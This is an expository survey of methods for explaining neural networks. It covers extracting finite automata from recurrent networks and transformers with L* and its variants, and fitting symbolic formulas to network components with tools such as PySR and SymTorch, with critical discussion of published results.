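The extraction methods of the 1990s divided the space of state vectors into cells and treated each cell as one state. In Omlin and Giles's 1996 version, the user divides the range of each number in the vector into q equal intervals. The method starts in the cell of the initial vector, feeds the network every symbol, records which cells the new vectors fall into, and repeats this from each new cell. The first vector to reach a cell represents the whole cell, so its classification and transitions become those of the automaton's state.

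With q = 2, the flawed parity network has one cell below 0.5 and one above, and the method returns the correct parity automaton. The method misses the slow decay of h because it follows only the first vector in each cell.

The larger problem is the number of cells, which is q^d for a vector of d numbers. Omlin and Giles worked with 8 numbers, which gives 256 cells for q = 2. The smallest networks in the study by Weiss and colleagues had 2^50 cells, or about 10^15. When Weiss and colleagues ran the method on their own networks, it could not finish any automaton in 1,000 seconds. The partial automata often had more than 60,000 states and covered almost no strings of length 1,000. They often agreed with the network on over 99% of the strings they covered, but this is weak evidence because, with so many cells, nearly every vector may have had its own cell.

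Other researchers collected the vectors that a network reaches on real data and grouped them with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. This keeps the automaton small, but the user must choose the number of clusters in advance. If a cluster mixes vectors that the network treats differently, the method does not correct the mistake.

### Angluin's L* algorithm

L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987, doesn't need the state vectors. It learns a DFA from a teacher that answers two kinds of query. For a membership query, the teacher reports whether a given string belongs to the language. For an equivalence query, it reports whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if not, returns a counterexample, which is a string on which the automaton is wrong.

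L* records the answers in an observation table. Each row belongs to a prefix and each column to a suffix, and the entry is the answer for the prefix followed by the suffix. If two prefixes have different rows, they lead to different states, because adding some suffix makes one an accepted string and the other a rejected one. If their rows are equal, it assumes for now that they lead to the same state. The table is closed when adding one symbol to the prefix of any known state always gives a row that already belongs to a known state.

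For parity, L* starts with the empty string ε as its only suffix. Membership queries for ε, 0 and 1 return "no", "no" and "yes". The row for 1 is new, so 1 leads to a second state. Queries for 10 and 11 then determine that state's transitions.

| Prefix | Suffix ε | What L* concludes |
|---|---|---|
| ε | no | start state, "even" |
| 0 | no | 0 leads from "even" back to "even" |
| 1 | yes | 1 leads from "even" to a new state, "odd" |
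| 10 | yes | 0 leads from "odd" back to "odd" |
| 11 | no | 1 leads from "odd" to "even" |

The table is now closed. Five membership queries have produced the correct two-state automaton, and one equivalence query confirms it.

Other languages, such as the set of strings that contain two 1s in a row, require counterexamples. The answers for ε, 0 and 1 are all "no", so L* first proposes a one-state automaton that rejects everything. If the teacher returns the counterexample 11, L* adds the suffix 1 as a second column. This column separates the prefix 1 from ε, because 11 is in the language and 1 is not. After further membership queries, L* proposes the correct automaton, which has three states.

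L* never proposes an automaton with more states than the smallest correct one, and its running time is polynomial in that number and the length of the counterexamples. Membership queries are easy to answer by running the trained network on the string. Equivalence queries are hard because there are infinitely many strings to compare. The flawed parity network gives the correct output for all five membership queries, so L* proposes the parity automaton for it too. The difference appears only on strings such as a 1 followed by 68 zeros.

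### Answering equivalence queries with a recurrent network

Weiss and colleagues answer equivalence queries approximately by comparing the automaton from L* with a second automaton made of cells in the network's state space. They begin with one cell for the whole space and split a cell only when real inputs show that it is too coarse.

The method explores both automata in parallel, from short strings to longer ones, and pairs each cell with the L* state that the same string reaches. If the network and the L* automaton classify a visited string differently, the method returns that string to L* as a counterexample.

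A conflict can also arise when two strings, w1 and w2, reach the same cell but different L* states. The L* automaton has no redundant states, so for some suffix s it accepts only one of w1s and w2s. The method runs w1s and w2s through the network. If the network classifies either one differently from the L* automaton, that string is a counterexample. Otherwise the network also accepts only one of them, so it distinguishes w1 from w2, and the method splits the cell with a support vector machine, a classifier that fits a boundary between groups of points.

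In the parity network, ε and 1 both start in the single cell, but L* has assigned them to the states "even" and "odd". The network rejects ε and accepts 1, as the L* automaton predicts, so the method separates h = 0 from h = 1, after which the two automata match.

Each such split adds only one cell, however long the state vector is. Every counterexample is a string on which the network and the proposed automaton really disagree, and the extracted automaton separates two states only if the network classified some strings differently. The extracted automaton is therefore never more complicated than the network's behaviour, but it can be too simple. To stop the method from accepting a tiny automaton too early, Weiss and colleagues start it with one accepted and one rejected string and make the first split much finer, along up to ten dimensions. The method would still accept the parity automaton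 for the flawed network, because the exploration ends after a few short strings.

### What the recurrent networks had learned

Weiss and colleagues first tried their method on the Tomita grammars, seven small regular languages that have served as a benchmark since 1982. One contains all strings without 000, and another contains all strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. The automata for these languages have at most five states. The method recovered the correct automaton from each of seven trained networks in under two seconds.

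They then generated random languages over three letters, each defined by a ten-state automaton, and trained networks with 50, 100 or 500 units per layer. Eight of the nine extracted automata had 10 or 11 states, and the ninth had 155. Average agreement with the networks was at least 99.8%, even on strings of length 1,000. In a larger set of 54 experiments, the method extracted an automaton for exactly the target language in 36. In one case it accepted a two-state automaton that described the network poorly.

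Balanced parentheses were a harder test. The strings could contain the letters a to z and parentheses, and every opening parenthesis needed a matching closing one. No DFA accepts exactly this language, because it would have to count open parentheses without limit. Weiss and colleagues trained two networks to 100% accuracy on about 44,600 strings. L* produced a series of automata, each correct up to some nesting depth, and each counterexample raised the depth by one until it reached 8. With random sampling in place of the cell method, the depth stayed at 2 for one network and 3 for the other.

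One of the last counterexamples for the first network was a string with unbalanced parentheses that the network accepted. The extracted automaton contained the same error. The network had fitted peculiarities of its training data, and neither its perfect training score nor random sampling had revealed this.

Extraction failed most clearly on a network trained to recognise simple email addresses, which had classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, the method found that the network also accepted "25.net", "2hs.net" and "5x.nem", none of which contains an @ sign. But the method never produced a usable automaton. After about three minutes, L* proposed an automaton with 134 states, whose accuracy on the training set was close to random, and the next refinement ran out of time. Extraction therefore found errors in the network without explaining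 its decisions. A user could compute a sufficient reason why a network accepts a particular string from an extracted automaton, but only if the automaton is accurate.

### Two ways to extract automata from transformers

Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, process all positions of a string in parallel. Each position draws on the others through attention, and no vector passes from one symbol to the next, so it is not obvious what could serve as the state vector.

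Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, hold that transformers lack states like those of a recurrent network. They therefore train a recurrent network to imitate both the transformer's answers and the internal vector from which the transformer computes them. Then they apply the method of Weiss and colleagues to the recurrent network.

Zhang, Wei and Sun extracted automata from BERT-type transformers trained on 16 regular languages. For the eight languages the transformer had learned perfectly, the automaton agreed with it on every test string. For four languages it had failed to learn, including binary numbers divisible by 3, agreement was only 69% to 76%. Some of the extracted automata had around 30 states, although the correct ones have fewer than ten. They take this as evidence that the transformers memorised sequences, but an automaton that disagrees with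 the transformer on about three strings in ten is weak evidence of how the transformer works.

On parity, the transformer was right about half the time, which is no better than chance. The automaton agreed with the transformer on 99.6% of strings, but the recurrent network it was extracted from agreed with the transformer on only 49.9%. Surprisingly, the automaton must therefore have disagreed with the recurrent network on about half the strings. One possible reason is that the transformer gave nearly every string the same answer, which a trivial automaton can match.

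In *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, Adriaensen and Maene (2024) consider the intermediate network redundant and apply the method of Weiss and colleagues directly to the transformer's activations just before the output. A Moore machine is a DFA whose states carry arbitrary labels instead of just "accept" or "reject", so the transformer can also be trained on other tasks, such as predicting the automaton's state or the symbols that may come next. In their view, a transformer that recognises a regular language must simulate a state, but it computes that state from the whole string at once instead of updating it symbol by symbol.

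The two positions disagree less than they seem to. A transformer's final activations must encode the automaton's state if the training task is to predict that state, but they need to encode only the answer if the task is to accept or reject. For example, the automaton for strings with even numbers of both 0s and 1s has four states, but deciding membership requires only a yes-or-no answer. The transformer does not carry a state forward in either case, so whether it "has states" depends on whether a state must be something the network updates.

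Adriaensen and Maene trained small one-layer transformers to predict states on strings of length 32 and tested them at length 100. Their method recovered the target machine in 19 of 21 runs. Two of those successes were for parity, but the transformers in those runs made their first mistake after about 17 symbols on average, and near the end of the long strings their predictions were no better than chance. The method had checked only short strings, on which the transformers were correct, so it returned the parity automaton for networks that did not compute parity. The flawed recurrent network above shows the same problem.

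The method was more informative about transformers trained only on accepted strings. A garbage state is one from which no continuation leads to acceptance. For the language of strings that contain only 1s, the automaton enters such a state at the first 0. Accepted strings never reach a garbage state, so the training data contained no examples of one, and the extracted machines had none. For the all-1s language, these machines matched the transformers perfectly on the test set but differed from the target. Adriaensen and Maene show that a common measure, sequence accuracy, can be perfect for a transformer with this fault, because it rejects a string at the first symbol the model predicts to be invalid and ignores all later predictions.

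### Next-symbol labels and hard languages

Language models generate strings instead of accepting or rejecting them, so *Automata Learning and Identification of the Support of Language Models* (Bhattamishra, Hahn and Kanade, 2026) extracts an automaton for the strings that a model can generate. Because a model gives almost every string some tiny probability, the paper first applies a truncation rule that drops unlikely next symbols at each step, as text-generation software usually does. The strings that remain possible form the model's truncated support.

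Under such a rule, the model supplies extra labels for every prefix of each string it generates, indicating whether the string could end there and which symbols could come next. In the language (10)*, which consists of 10 repeated any number of times, the labels for the string 10 show that only 1 can come first, only 0 can follow 1, and the string can end after 10.

These labels provide information about strings outside the language. A string of 1s belongs to both the language of all-1s strings and the language of all binary strings, so accepting it doesn't distinguish the two, but its labels do because only the second language allows a 0. Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that any two different automata assign different labels to some string in the target language, provided that language is not empty.

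Learning can be slow even when the data contain enough information. Kearns and Valiant showed in 1994 that an efficient method for learning DFAs from random labelled examples would break standard cryptography, including RSA. Bhattamishra and colleagues show that next-symbol labels don't remove this obstacle. Their proof takes a hard-to-learn language of strings of length N and adds one final bit to each string. The new string is accepted if the original string was accepted or the final bit is 1. Before position N, either bit can come next, so the labels contain no information. The only informative label is whether a 0 may follow the first N bits, which is the same as whether the original language accepts those bits.

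Membership queries alone don't help enough either. For example, the language of all strings that end in a secret 40-bit sequence has an automaton with at most 41 states, but there are about 10^12 possible secrets. Any prefix can be extended to end in the secret, so the model allows both next symbols everywhere. A query with a 1,000-bit string rules out at most about 1,000 secrets, so a learner could need a billion such queries. Both results describe the worst case, and many languages are far easier to learn.

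Bhattamishra and colleagues get around this with generative queries, in which the learner supplies a prefix and the model completes it to a string in its support. For the secret-ending language, a single completion would contain the secret.

### An extension of L* for language models

The L*nsp algorithm replaces the equivalence query with a set of labelled strings sampled from the model, and runs L* until the proposed automaton matches all the labels. When a label doesn't match, the algorithm turns the mismatch into an ordinary counterexample. If the automaton is wrong about whether a prefix is a complete string, the prefix is the counterexample. If the automaton allows a symbol that the model forbids, the algorithm follows the automaton to an accepting state, which gives a string that the model rejects. If the model allows a symbol that the automaton forbids, a generative query produces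 a string that the automaton wrongly rejects.

Each counterexample adds at least one state, and the automaton never has more states than the smallest automaton that recognizes the model's support. If that support is regular, the algorithm finishes in polynomial time. With high probability, the automaton then gets every label right on nearly all strings the model generates. The guarantee doesn't cover strings the model rarely or never produces.

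Bhattamishra and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers on eleven languages: six Tomita grammars, parity, and four languages of balanced brackets with limited depth. The automata for these languages have between 2 and 86 states. L*nsp recovered most of the Tomita automata within about a second. For the bracket languages, including the one with 86 states, 100 sampled strings were usually enough. Plain L*, which used only accept-or-reject labels, failed on all three bracket automata it was tested on, even with 1,000 strings. About 99.5% of the sampled strings were correct, so the labels gave it little to learn from.

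For parity, L*nsp returned the two-state automaton with samples of up to 100 strings. With 1,000, most runs found more states, and one automaton had 26. The extra states came from the transformer, because L*nsp adds a state only after finding strings that the model treats differently. For example, the transformer wrongly excluded 001 followed by ten zeros.

All 1,000 strings that the transformer had generated were correct, so sampling revealed no fault. But Bhattamishra and colleagues combined the 26-state automaton with the correct one to get a third automaton that accepts exactly the strings on which the two differ. They used it to list 1,000 suspected errors within 16 seconds, and 987 of these were real.

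They also applied the method to two character-level language models from Meta, with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They described a language in the prompt, gave a few examples, restricted the output to the relevant symbols, and extracted an automaton from 100 generated strings.

| Language in the prompt | States in the correct automaton | Extracted, 1B model | Extracted, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
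| 10 repeated | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| no 000 | 4 | 7 | 35 |
| 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s | 5 | 61 | 128 |
| odd number of 1s | 2 | 31 | 39 |
| balanced brackets up to depth 4 | 6 | 53 | 99 |

The extracted automata got every label right on 94% to 100% of new strings. The correct parity automaton did so on none of the strings from the smaller model and 2.7% of those from the larger one, so it would describe either model very poorly. Bhattamishra and colleagues concede that the extracted automata, though good surrogates, are too large to understand by inspection, and they learned more by listing strings on which the two models' automata differ. In the bracket task, the smaller model often left one or two brackets unclosed.

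An extracted automaton also depends on the truncation rule. For the first language in the table, a slightly more permissive rule increased errors in the smaller model's automaton from 2 to over 500. The automaton therefore describes the model together with its prompt and sampling settings.

L*nsp becomes very slow when a model has learned its language badly. An automaton for the support of such a model typically needs thousands of states, and the algorithm found about 1,000 before it stalled, sometimes for more than a day. To close the table, it may have to check every combination of state, suffix and symbol. With 1,000 states and 1,000 suffixes, that is 2 million combinations for two symbols and 50 billion for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. For brackets of two types, the 7-billion-parameter model produced valid strings less than 30% of the time, and L*nsp had found no consistent automaton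 after more than 1,000 states. This kind of extraction works best on models that have nearly learned a simple language, one far simpler than ordinary text.

### Nested structure and numerical outputs

Some languages call for a richer model than a DFA. Visibly pushdown grammars can describe brackets nested to any depth. They divide the alphabet into opening, closing and neutral symbols and match each opening symbol with a closing one. da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, extract such grammars from any network that answers yes or no, including transformers. They replace the equivalence query with random samples, and in round i they test

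n = (1/ε)·(ln(1/δ) + i·ln 2)

samples. If none of them reveals a disagreement, the learner stops. The probability that it ever stops with an automaton that is wrong on more than a share ε of the sampling distribution is at most δ. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first round takes 369 samples.

An earlier learner for these grammars treated every badly nested string as rejected, without running the network on it. Da Silva and Yovine ran the network on these strings too. For a transformer trained on balanced brackets, the earlier procedure gave an automaton with 2 states, while theirs gave up to 53, because the transformer accepted some strings with unmatched brackets. The grammars from both procedures still agreed on every well-nested test string. Neither grammar shows the transformer's errors, because these grammars cannot represent them.

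A DFA also cannot express probabilities, but a weighted automaton can, because it assigns each string a number. It computes this number by multiplying the weights along each path the string can take through its states, then adding the products. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) uses a classical result to extract a weighted automaton from a network. Let H be the table whose entry for prefix p and suffix s is f(ps), the network's output on the combined string. A weighted automaton with d states can compute f if and only if the rank of H, the number of linearly independent rows, is at most d. For parity, every prefix has one of two rows, depending on whether its number of 1s is even or odd, so the rank is 2. The observation table in L* is a small part of H.

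In practice, one fills in H for prefixes and suffixes up to a chosen length and replaces the resulting table with its closest low-rank approximation. Even if prefixes and suffixes have at most one token, this table has 2.5 billion entries for a vocabulary of 50,000.

Agarwal and colleagues first convert a one-layer transformer into a recurrent network. Attention computes a weighted average, and a recurrent network can keep running totals for its numerator and denominator. But the weights depend on the last token, so the recurrent network must be given the last token before it reads the first. The construction reproduces attention at one position but does not show that the transformer works like a machine that reads from left to right.

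### Automaton states inside a transformer

An automaton can match a network's outputs perfectly (perfect fidelity) without reflecting how the network computes them (faithfulness). Suppose one parity network switches a value between 0 and 1 each time it reads a 1, and another counts the 1s and checks at the end whether the count is odd. L* returns the same two-state automaton for both. After reading 11, the first network is back at its initial value, which corresponds to the automaton's "even" state, while the second has stored the number 2 and has no single value that corresponds to "even".

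The cell method of Weiss and colleagues goes somewhat further than queries because it links the automaton's states to regions of the network's activation space. But it fits their boundaries to the observed vectors, which doesn't show that the network uses those regions.

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, looked for automaton states in the network itself. They trained transformers similar to GPT-2 to write out the current state after every step, a form of chain-of-thought reasoning. For parity, the simplest task of this kind, the model would write "even" or "odd" after each symbol. Their main tasks had 60 states and 60 possible inputs, and the multiplication table of a mathematical group determined the transitions.

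To find the components responsible, Zhang, Du and colleagues replaced one component's activation with its value from a different prompt and measured how the probabilities of the possible answers changed. The late feed-forward layers mattered most at the position where the model predicts the next state. The units in these layers, called neurons, are like those in the exclusive-or network. In the last layer, the researchers could assign 90% of the neurons each to a particular state. Such a neuron is active mainly for the combinations of previous state and input that lead to its state.

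They then compared the sets of active neurons, N and N′, for pairs of prompts:

overlap = |N ∩ N′| / |N ∪ N′|

The overlap was close to 1 when both prompts led to the same state and close to 0 when they led to different states. An automaton should produce this pattern, because its state does not record how it was reached. But the last layers of any network that outputs the next state correctly must differ between states, so part of the result follows from the task. The replacement experiment is stronger evidence because it tests what the output depends on, although it identifies only whole layers, not the neurons for individual states.

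The model also relies heavily on the steps it writes out. When Zhang, Du and colleagues put errors into earlier written states but left the latest one correct, the model still predicted the next state almost perfectly. When they changed the latest one, accuracy fell to 1.7%. The text carries the state from one step to the next and the neurons apply the transition rule to it, so the automaton they found consists of the network and its written output together.

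It also generalizes poorly to sequences longer than those in training. After training on sequences of up to 20 inputs, the model solved 99% of sequences of length 20, 24% at length 24 and none at length 30. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, solved all of them. A true automaton works at any length, so the neurons seem to implement the transition table but not everything needed to apply it repeatedly.

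### State machines for reasoning traces

Some researchers also describe the long reasoning texts of language models as state machines. Shahariar, Nazari and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Hierarchical Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, define six states: setting up the problem, deducing, trying an additional strategy, expressing uncertainty, backtracking and concluding. They had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, assign one of these labels to every sentence or paragraph. From the labels they estimated transition probabilities:

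P(b | a) = number of times b follows a / number of times any state follows a

They analysed three open models, one of them at two levels of reasoning effort, on 30 competition mathematics problems and 50 science questions. On the mathematics problems, the setting with the shortest traces (about 30 labelled steps on average) solved 43%, and the one with the longest (about 226) solved 83%. On the science questions, the longest traces did not give the best accuracy. With only four settings, it is hard to separate the effect of length from other differences between the models.

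Unlike in a DFA, no input symbol determines the next state in these machines, and almost any state may follow any other. A DFA for parity predicts the answer for every string, while a table of transition probabilities only describes what tends to come next. Shahariar and colleagues also report that all the models move through the same six states, but these were the only ones the labelling allowed. They state that the framework describes the text a model produces, not its internal mechanisms. It can show that one model backtracks more often than another, but not what inside the model causes it to backtrack.

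## Equations fitted to the parts of a network

Many networks used in science take measurements instead of symbols and output a quantity, such as an acceleration or a temperature. A short equation is a more natural explanation of such a network than an automaton. Symbolic regression is a search for a short formula that fits data well. To explain a network with it, researchers record the inputs and outputs of the network, or of one part of it, and search for a formula that relates them.

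### Formulas as trees

A search program stores each formula as a tree. The leaves are variables and constants, and every other node is an operation on the nodes below it. The usual measure of a formula's complexity is its number of nodes. *The Physics Behind ML-based Quark-Gluon Taggers* (Vent, Winterhalder and Plehn, 2026) gives the example 3x + a, which has a complexity of five because it has three leaves (3, x and a) and two operations (multiplication and addition).

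Users can make some operations add more to a formula's complexity. If a sine and an exponential count as three nodes each, sin(3.144x)·exp(−1.981t) has a complexity of 13: six for those two operations, four for the constants and variables, and three for the multiplications.

Several formulas reproduce the exclusive-or network's outputs at the four corners but give different values between those corners. In this table, squaring and absolute value (abs) each count as one node.

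| Formula | Nodes | Value at (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| (x1 − x2)² | 4 | 0 |
| 1 − abs(x1 + x2 − 1) | 8 | 1 |
| x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2 | 9 | 0.5 |

A search given only the corners should return (x1 − x2)², the shortest of the three formulas, but this gives 0 at (0.5, 0.5), where the network outputs 1. With data from the whole square, only the second formula fits, and it equals the network's output wherever x1 + x2 is at least 0. The search can express it this way only if the user allows absolute values. The result therefore depends on the sampled inputs and the permitted operations as well as on the network.

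### How PySR searches and chooses

PySR is an open-source program for symbolic regression that improves formulas by a process modelled on evolution. Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026), in *SymTorch*, summarise its steps:

1. PySR starts with several separate populations of formulas.
2. It picks a few formulas from a population, usually two, and compares their fitness, which combines accuracy and simplicity. The fittest wins with a set probability, so a worse formula sometimes gets through.
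3. It copies the winner and changes the copy. A mutation alters, adds or removes a node, as when x1 − x2 becomes (x1 − x2)². A crossover swaps branches between two formulas. PySR may then reject the new formula, with a probability that depends on its fitness.
4. After a round of these contests, it may simplify formulas, for example from x + x + x to 3x, and adjust their constants to reduce the error.
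5. Later, some formulas move from one population to another.

Throughout the search, PySR keeps the most accurate formula it has found at each complexity. Together these formulas form a trade-off curve between error and length, also called a Pareto front. To pick one of them, PySR compares each formula j with the next simpler one on the curve:

score(j) = −log(loss(j) / loss(j − 1)) / (complexity(j) − complexity(j − 1))

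The loss is the error on the data. The score is high if a few extra nodes reduce the loss by a large factor. By default, PySR chooses the formula with the highest score among those whose loss is less than 1.5 times the smallest loss on the curve.

Tan and colleagues publish the curve for a network trained on particles that interact by an inverse-square law. The table shows the last five formulas on that curve, omitting an overall factor and an added constant. Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical distances between two particles, r is the total distance, and m2 is the mass of the particle exerting the force.

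| Complexity | Formula | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Δx / r³ | 0.0687 | 0.10 |
| 14 | m2·Δx / r³ | 0.0513 | 0.15 |
| 16 | m2·(Δx + Δy) / r³ | 0.0260 | 0.34 |
| 18 | m2·(Δx + 0.59Δy) / r³ | 0.0128 | 0.35 |
| 20 | (m2 + 0.06)·(Δx + 0.59Δy) / r³ | 0.0125 | 0.01 |

PySR chose the formula with 18 nodes. The next formula adds 0.06 to the mass, which makes no physical sense and hardly reduces the loss.

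PySR's rule can also select a poor formula. Tan and colleagues fitted formulas to the answers of a small language model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, when it converted Celsius to Fahrenheit. The curve included the correct formula, 9/5·x + 32, but the rule selected a much longer one. As printed, that formula gives about 32 for 30 °C, where the correct answer is 86. This is a reason to read the whole curve before accepting the recommended formula.

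### Why a component is easier to fit than a network

The number of possible formulas grows very quickly with the number of variables and operations. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, reduce the problem by dividing it. Suppose that a quantity z depends on 100 moments in time, with five measurements at each, in the following way:

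z = f( g(x1) + g(x2) + … + g(x100) )

Suppose also that finding either f or g alone requires trying a billion formulas. The data contain the measurements and z but not the values of g, so a search on the data has to test f and g together, which makes 10⁹ × 10⁹ = 10¹⁸ combinations. A neural network with the same structure would have one part for g and another for f. After training, researchers can record each part's inputs and outputs and search for the two functions separately, trying 2 × 10⁹ formulas in total. In general, if each function has N candidates, searching separately reduces the number of trials from about N² to 2N.

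These figures indicate the size of the problem, not the running time, because a genetic algorithm doesn't try every candidate. The reduction depends on the network having learned f and g in separate parts. Tan and colleagues warn that a network without a suitable structure may spread one function over several components, so a formula fitted to any one of them would describe only part of that function.

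### Force laws from a graph network

Cranmer and colleagues used graph networks, whose structure resembles Newtonian mechanics. Each particle is a node and each interacting pair is an edge. An edge function takes the properties of two particles and outputs a list of numbers called a message. The network adds up the messages that arrive at a particle, and a node function turns the sum into the particle's acceleration. In mechanics, the forces on a particle also add up, and dividing the total by the particle's mass gives the acceleration.

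The researchers trained the networks on accelerations, not forces, but there is a reason to expect forces in the messages. If a particle has one neighbour, the node function must turn one message into the effect of one force. With several neighbours, it receives the sum of the messages and must output the sum of the effects, so it must be linear in the message. If a message has as many components as the force, this linear function is invertible, so each message is a linear transformation of the force, such as a rotated or stretched copy. The argument fails if messages have many more components than the force, because many different messages can then have the same effect.

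Cranmer and colleagues tested this on simulated particles with six kinds of interaction, including springs, electric charges and inverse-square attraction. They used R² to measure how well linear combinations of the true force components matched the strongest message components. R² is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the force explains none of the variation. For inverse-square attraction in two dimensions, R² was 0.004 for a network with 100 message components and 0.993 for one with two. A network with 100 components and a penalty on large messages reached 0.990. But on charged particles in two dimensions, the network with the penalty reached only 0.004, compared with 0.947 for the two-component network.

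They then fitted formulas to the strongest message component with Eureqa, an older program than PySR. To make the search easier, they supplied the distance r and the displacements Δx, Δy and Δz as ready-made variables. For inverse-square attraction in three dimensions, the result was:

message ≈ (0.021·Δx·m2 − 0.077·Δy·m2) / r³

The power of three is correct, because the strength of the force falls as 1/r² and its direction contributes a factor such as Δx/r. But the simulated force was proportional to m1·m2, and the formula lacks m1, the mass of the particle that receives the message.

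Tan and colleagues found the same omission in their own experiments. They explain that the edge function can compute each neighbour's contribution to the acceleration instead of the force, so the node function doesn't need to divide by m1. Both versions predict the same accelerations, so the network can fit the training data equally well with either the textbook version or the other one. The formula can therefore correctly describe the network's component without being the law a physicist was looking for.

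### A formula for dark matter

Cranmer and colleagues also applied the method to a problem with no known formula. Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos, and cosmologists want to predict how much denser than average the matter around a halo is from the halos nearby. A simulation of the universe supplied 215,854 halos. The graph network connected halos within about 150 million light years of one another, and its messages turned out to have a single informative component. Fitting the edge and node functions gave:

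δi ≈ C1 + ei / (C2 + C3·Mi)

ei = Σ (C4 + Mj) / (C5 + (C6·dij)^C7)

Here δi is the excess density at halo i, Mi is its mass, dij is its distance from halo j, and C1 to C7 are fitted constants. The sum runs over the other halos, so ei measures how much mass lies nearby, with closer halos generally counting for more. This formula had an average error of 0.0882, compared with 0.121 for a formula designed by hand. It has seven constants and the hand-designed formula has three, but with over 200,000 halos, the four extra constants are unlikely to account for much of the improvement.

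As a further test, the researchers hid the densest halos, about 20% of the data, and repeated the whole procedure. They obtained a formula of the same form.

| Average error | Halos used in training | Hidden, denser halos |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

The formula predicted the hidden halos much more accurately than the network did. This is a success for cosmology, but it makes the formula a worse explanation of the network, because their errors imply that the two differ by at least 0.05 on average on those halos. The researchers had also refitted the constants to the simulation data instead of the network's outputs. The final formula is therefore best understood as a model of the halos, found with the network's help.

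### Automating the method with SymTorch

SymTorch, the software that Tan and colleagues released, applies this procedure to any component of a network written in the PyTorch library. It records the component's inputs and outputs, runs PySR on each output, and can replace the component with the chosen formula. The rest of the network can then continue training with the formula in place.

Tan and colleagues repeated the particle experiment with four force laws and five ways of training the graph network, and in each case searched for formulas for two message components. By their count, 30 of the 40 searches recovered the correct form, although some of these formulas lacked one of the two coordinates. All 16 searches succeeded for the networks that had two message components from the start and those that SymTorch gradually pruned during training, but only four of eight succeeded for the ordinary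 network with 100 components. On charged particles, the ordinary network predicted slightly better than the pruned one, with an error of 18.2 against 19.4, yet neither of the two components searched yielded the force law. A network can therefore predict well even if none of its components computes the force in a readable way.

They also recovered solutions of three differential equations. Each network had only ten measurements to train on, but its training penalised any output that violated the relevant equation. PySR then fitted a formula to 5,000 outputs of each trained network.

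| System | True solution | Recovered formula |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | sin(3.142x)·exp(−1.974t) | sin(3.144x)·exp(−1.981t) |
| Wave | sin(3.142x)·cos(2.105t) | sin(3.147x)·cos(2.105t) |
| Damped oscillator | 1.005·exp(−2t)·cos(19.90t − 0.10) | exp(−2.000t)·cos(19.625t) |

The first two formulas are nearly exact, and the third misses a small shift in the oscillation. Finding these formulas was easier than discovering a law, because the researchers supplied the form of each differential equation and the search only had to find its solution.

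The Lorenz system, which was harder, consists of three equations whose solutions are chaotic, meaning that small errors grow exponentially. Tan and colleagues mixed its three variables into ten measurements. They trained a network to compress the ten measurements into three numbers, predict how these change, and convert the result back. After a suitable linear change of coordinates, the formulas fitted to the part that predicts the changes traced out the system's two-lobed shape.

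Two of the three recovered formulas, however, contain products of three variables, so the formulas are not the Lorenz equations in other coordinates. The Lorenz equations multiply at most two variables together, and no linear change of coordinates can alter this. The extra terms must come from errors in the network or in the fit. The network was more accurate than the formulas on the training trajectory, but the formulas had much lower errors than the network on 200 new trajectories. Here too, the formulas were better at predicting the system than at reproducing the network.

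### Local formulas with SLIME

When a component is too complicated for one formula, a formula may still fit its behaviour near a single input. LIME fits a linear model there. SLIME, which Fong and Motani introduced in 2025, instead fits a formula to both artificial data points and real ones from near the input.

Tan and colleagues compared SLIME with LIME on eight tabular datasets, at five inputs each. For the six classification tasks, they used the Kullback-Leibler divergence at the chosen input, which is zero if the explanation and the network give the same class probabilities. For the two regression tasks, they used the squared error over the neighbourhood. Averaging their published results over the five inputs gives:

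| Dataset | Features | Measure | LIME | SLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4 | divergence | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Wine | 13 | divergence | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | divergence | 1.03 | 0.00 |
| Diabetes | 8 | divergence | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| German credit | 61 | divergence | 1.32 | 0.00 |
| Adult income | 108 | divergence | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| California housing | 8 | squared error | 14.46 | 0.37 |
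| Concrete strength | 8 | squared error | 1.67 | 0.07 |

SLIME's divergence was lower than LIME's on average in every dataset, but not at every input. For one person in the income data, LIME's divergence was 0.00 and SLIME's was 0.68.

The comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of formulas over linear models. On the housing data, LIME's R² ranged from −6.6 to −74, and a negative R² means that the explanation predicts worse than a constant. A linear model with a constant term could hardly score so low if it were fitted to points from the same neighbourhood as the test points. LIME ran with its default settings, so it had most likely fitted its model to points spread differently from those in the test.

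SLIME's fit was also modest in absolute terms, with a median R² of about 0.2 and negative values at four of the ten regression inputs. Some of its formulas are hard to interpret. One for concrete strength contains the sine of an input, probably because the sine improved the fit rather than because strength depends on it.

### Formulas in place of language-model layers

Tan and colleagues also replaced feed-forward layers in the 1.5-billion-parameter version of the language model Qwen2.5. Each layer takes 1,536 numbers and outputs 1,536, far too many for symbolic regression. So they reduced the input to 32 numbers and the output to 8 using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. They then fitted eight formulas per layer.

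They measured the damage by the rise in perplexity, which is higher when a model gives less probability to the words that actually follow. The original model's perplexity was about 10.8. To separate the two sources of damage, they also ran two tests. One applied only the compression, with the original layer still running in between, and the other removed the layer.

| Layers replaced | Formulas | Compression only | Layer removed | Gain in speed with formulas |
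|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.44 | +0.45 | +0.57 | 2.4% |
| 4 | +2.55 | +2.96 | +3.82 | 9.8% |
| 7 | +6.38 | +10.06 | +9.26 | 18.7% |

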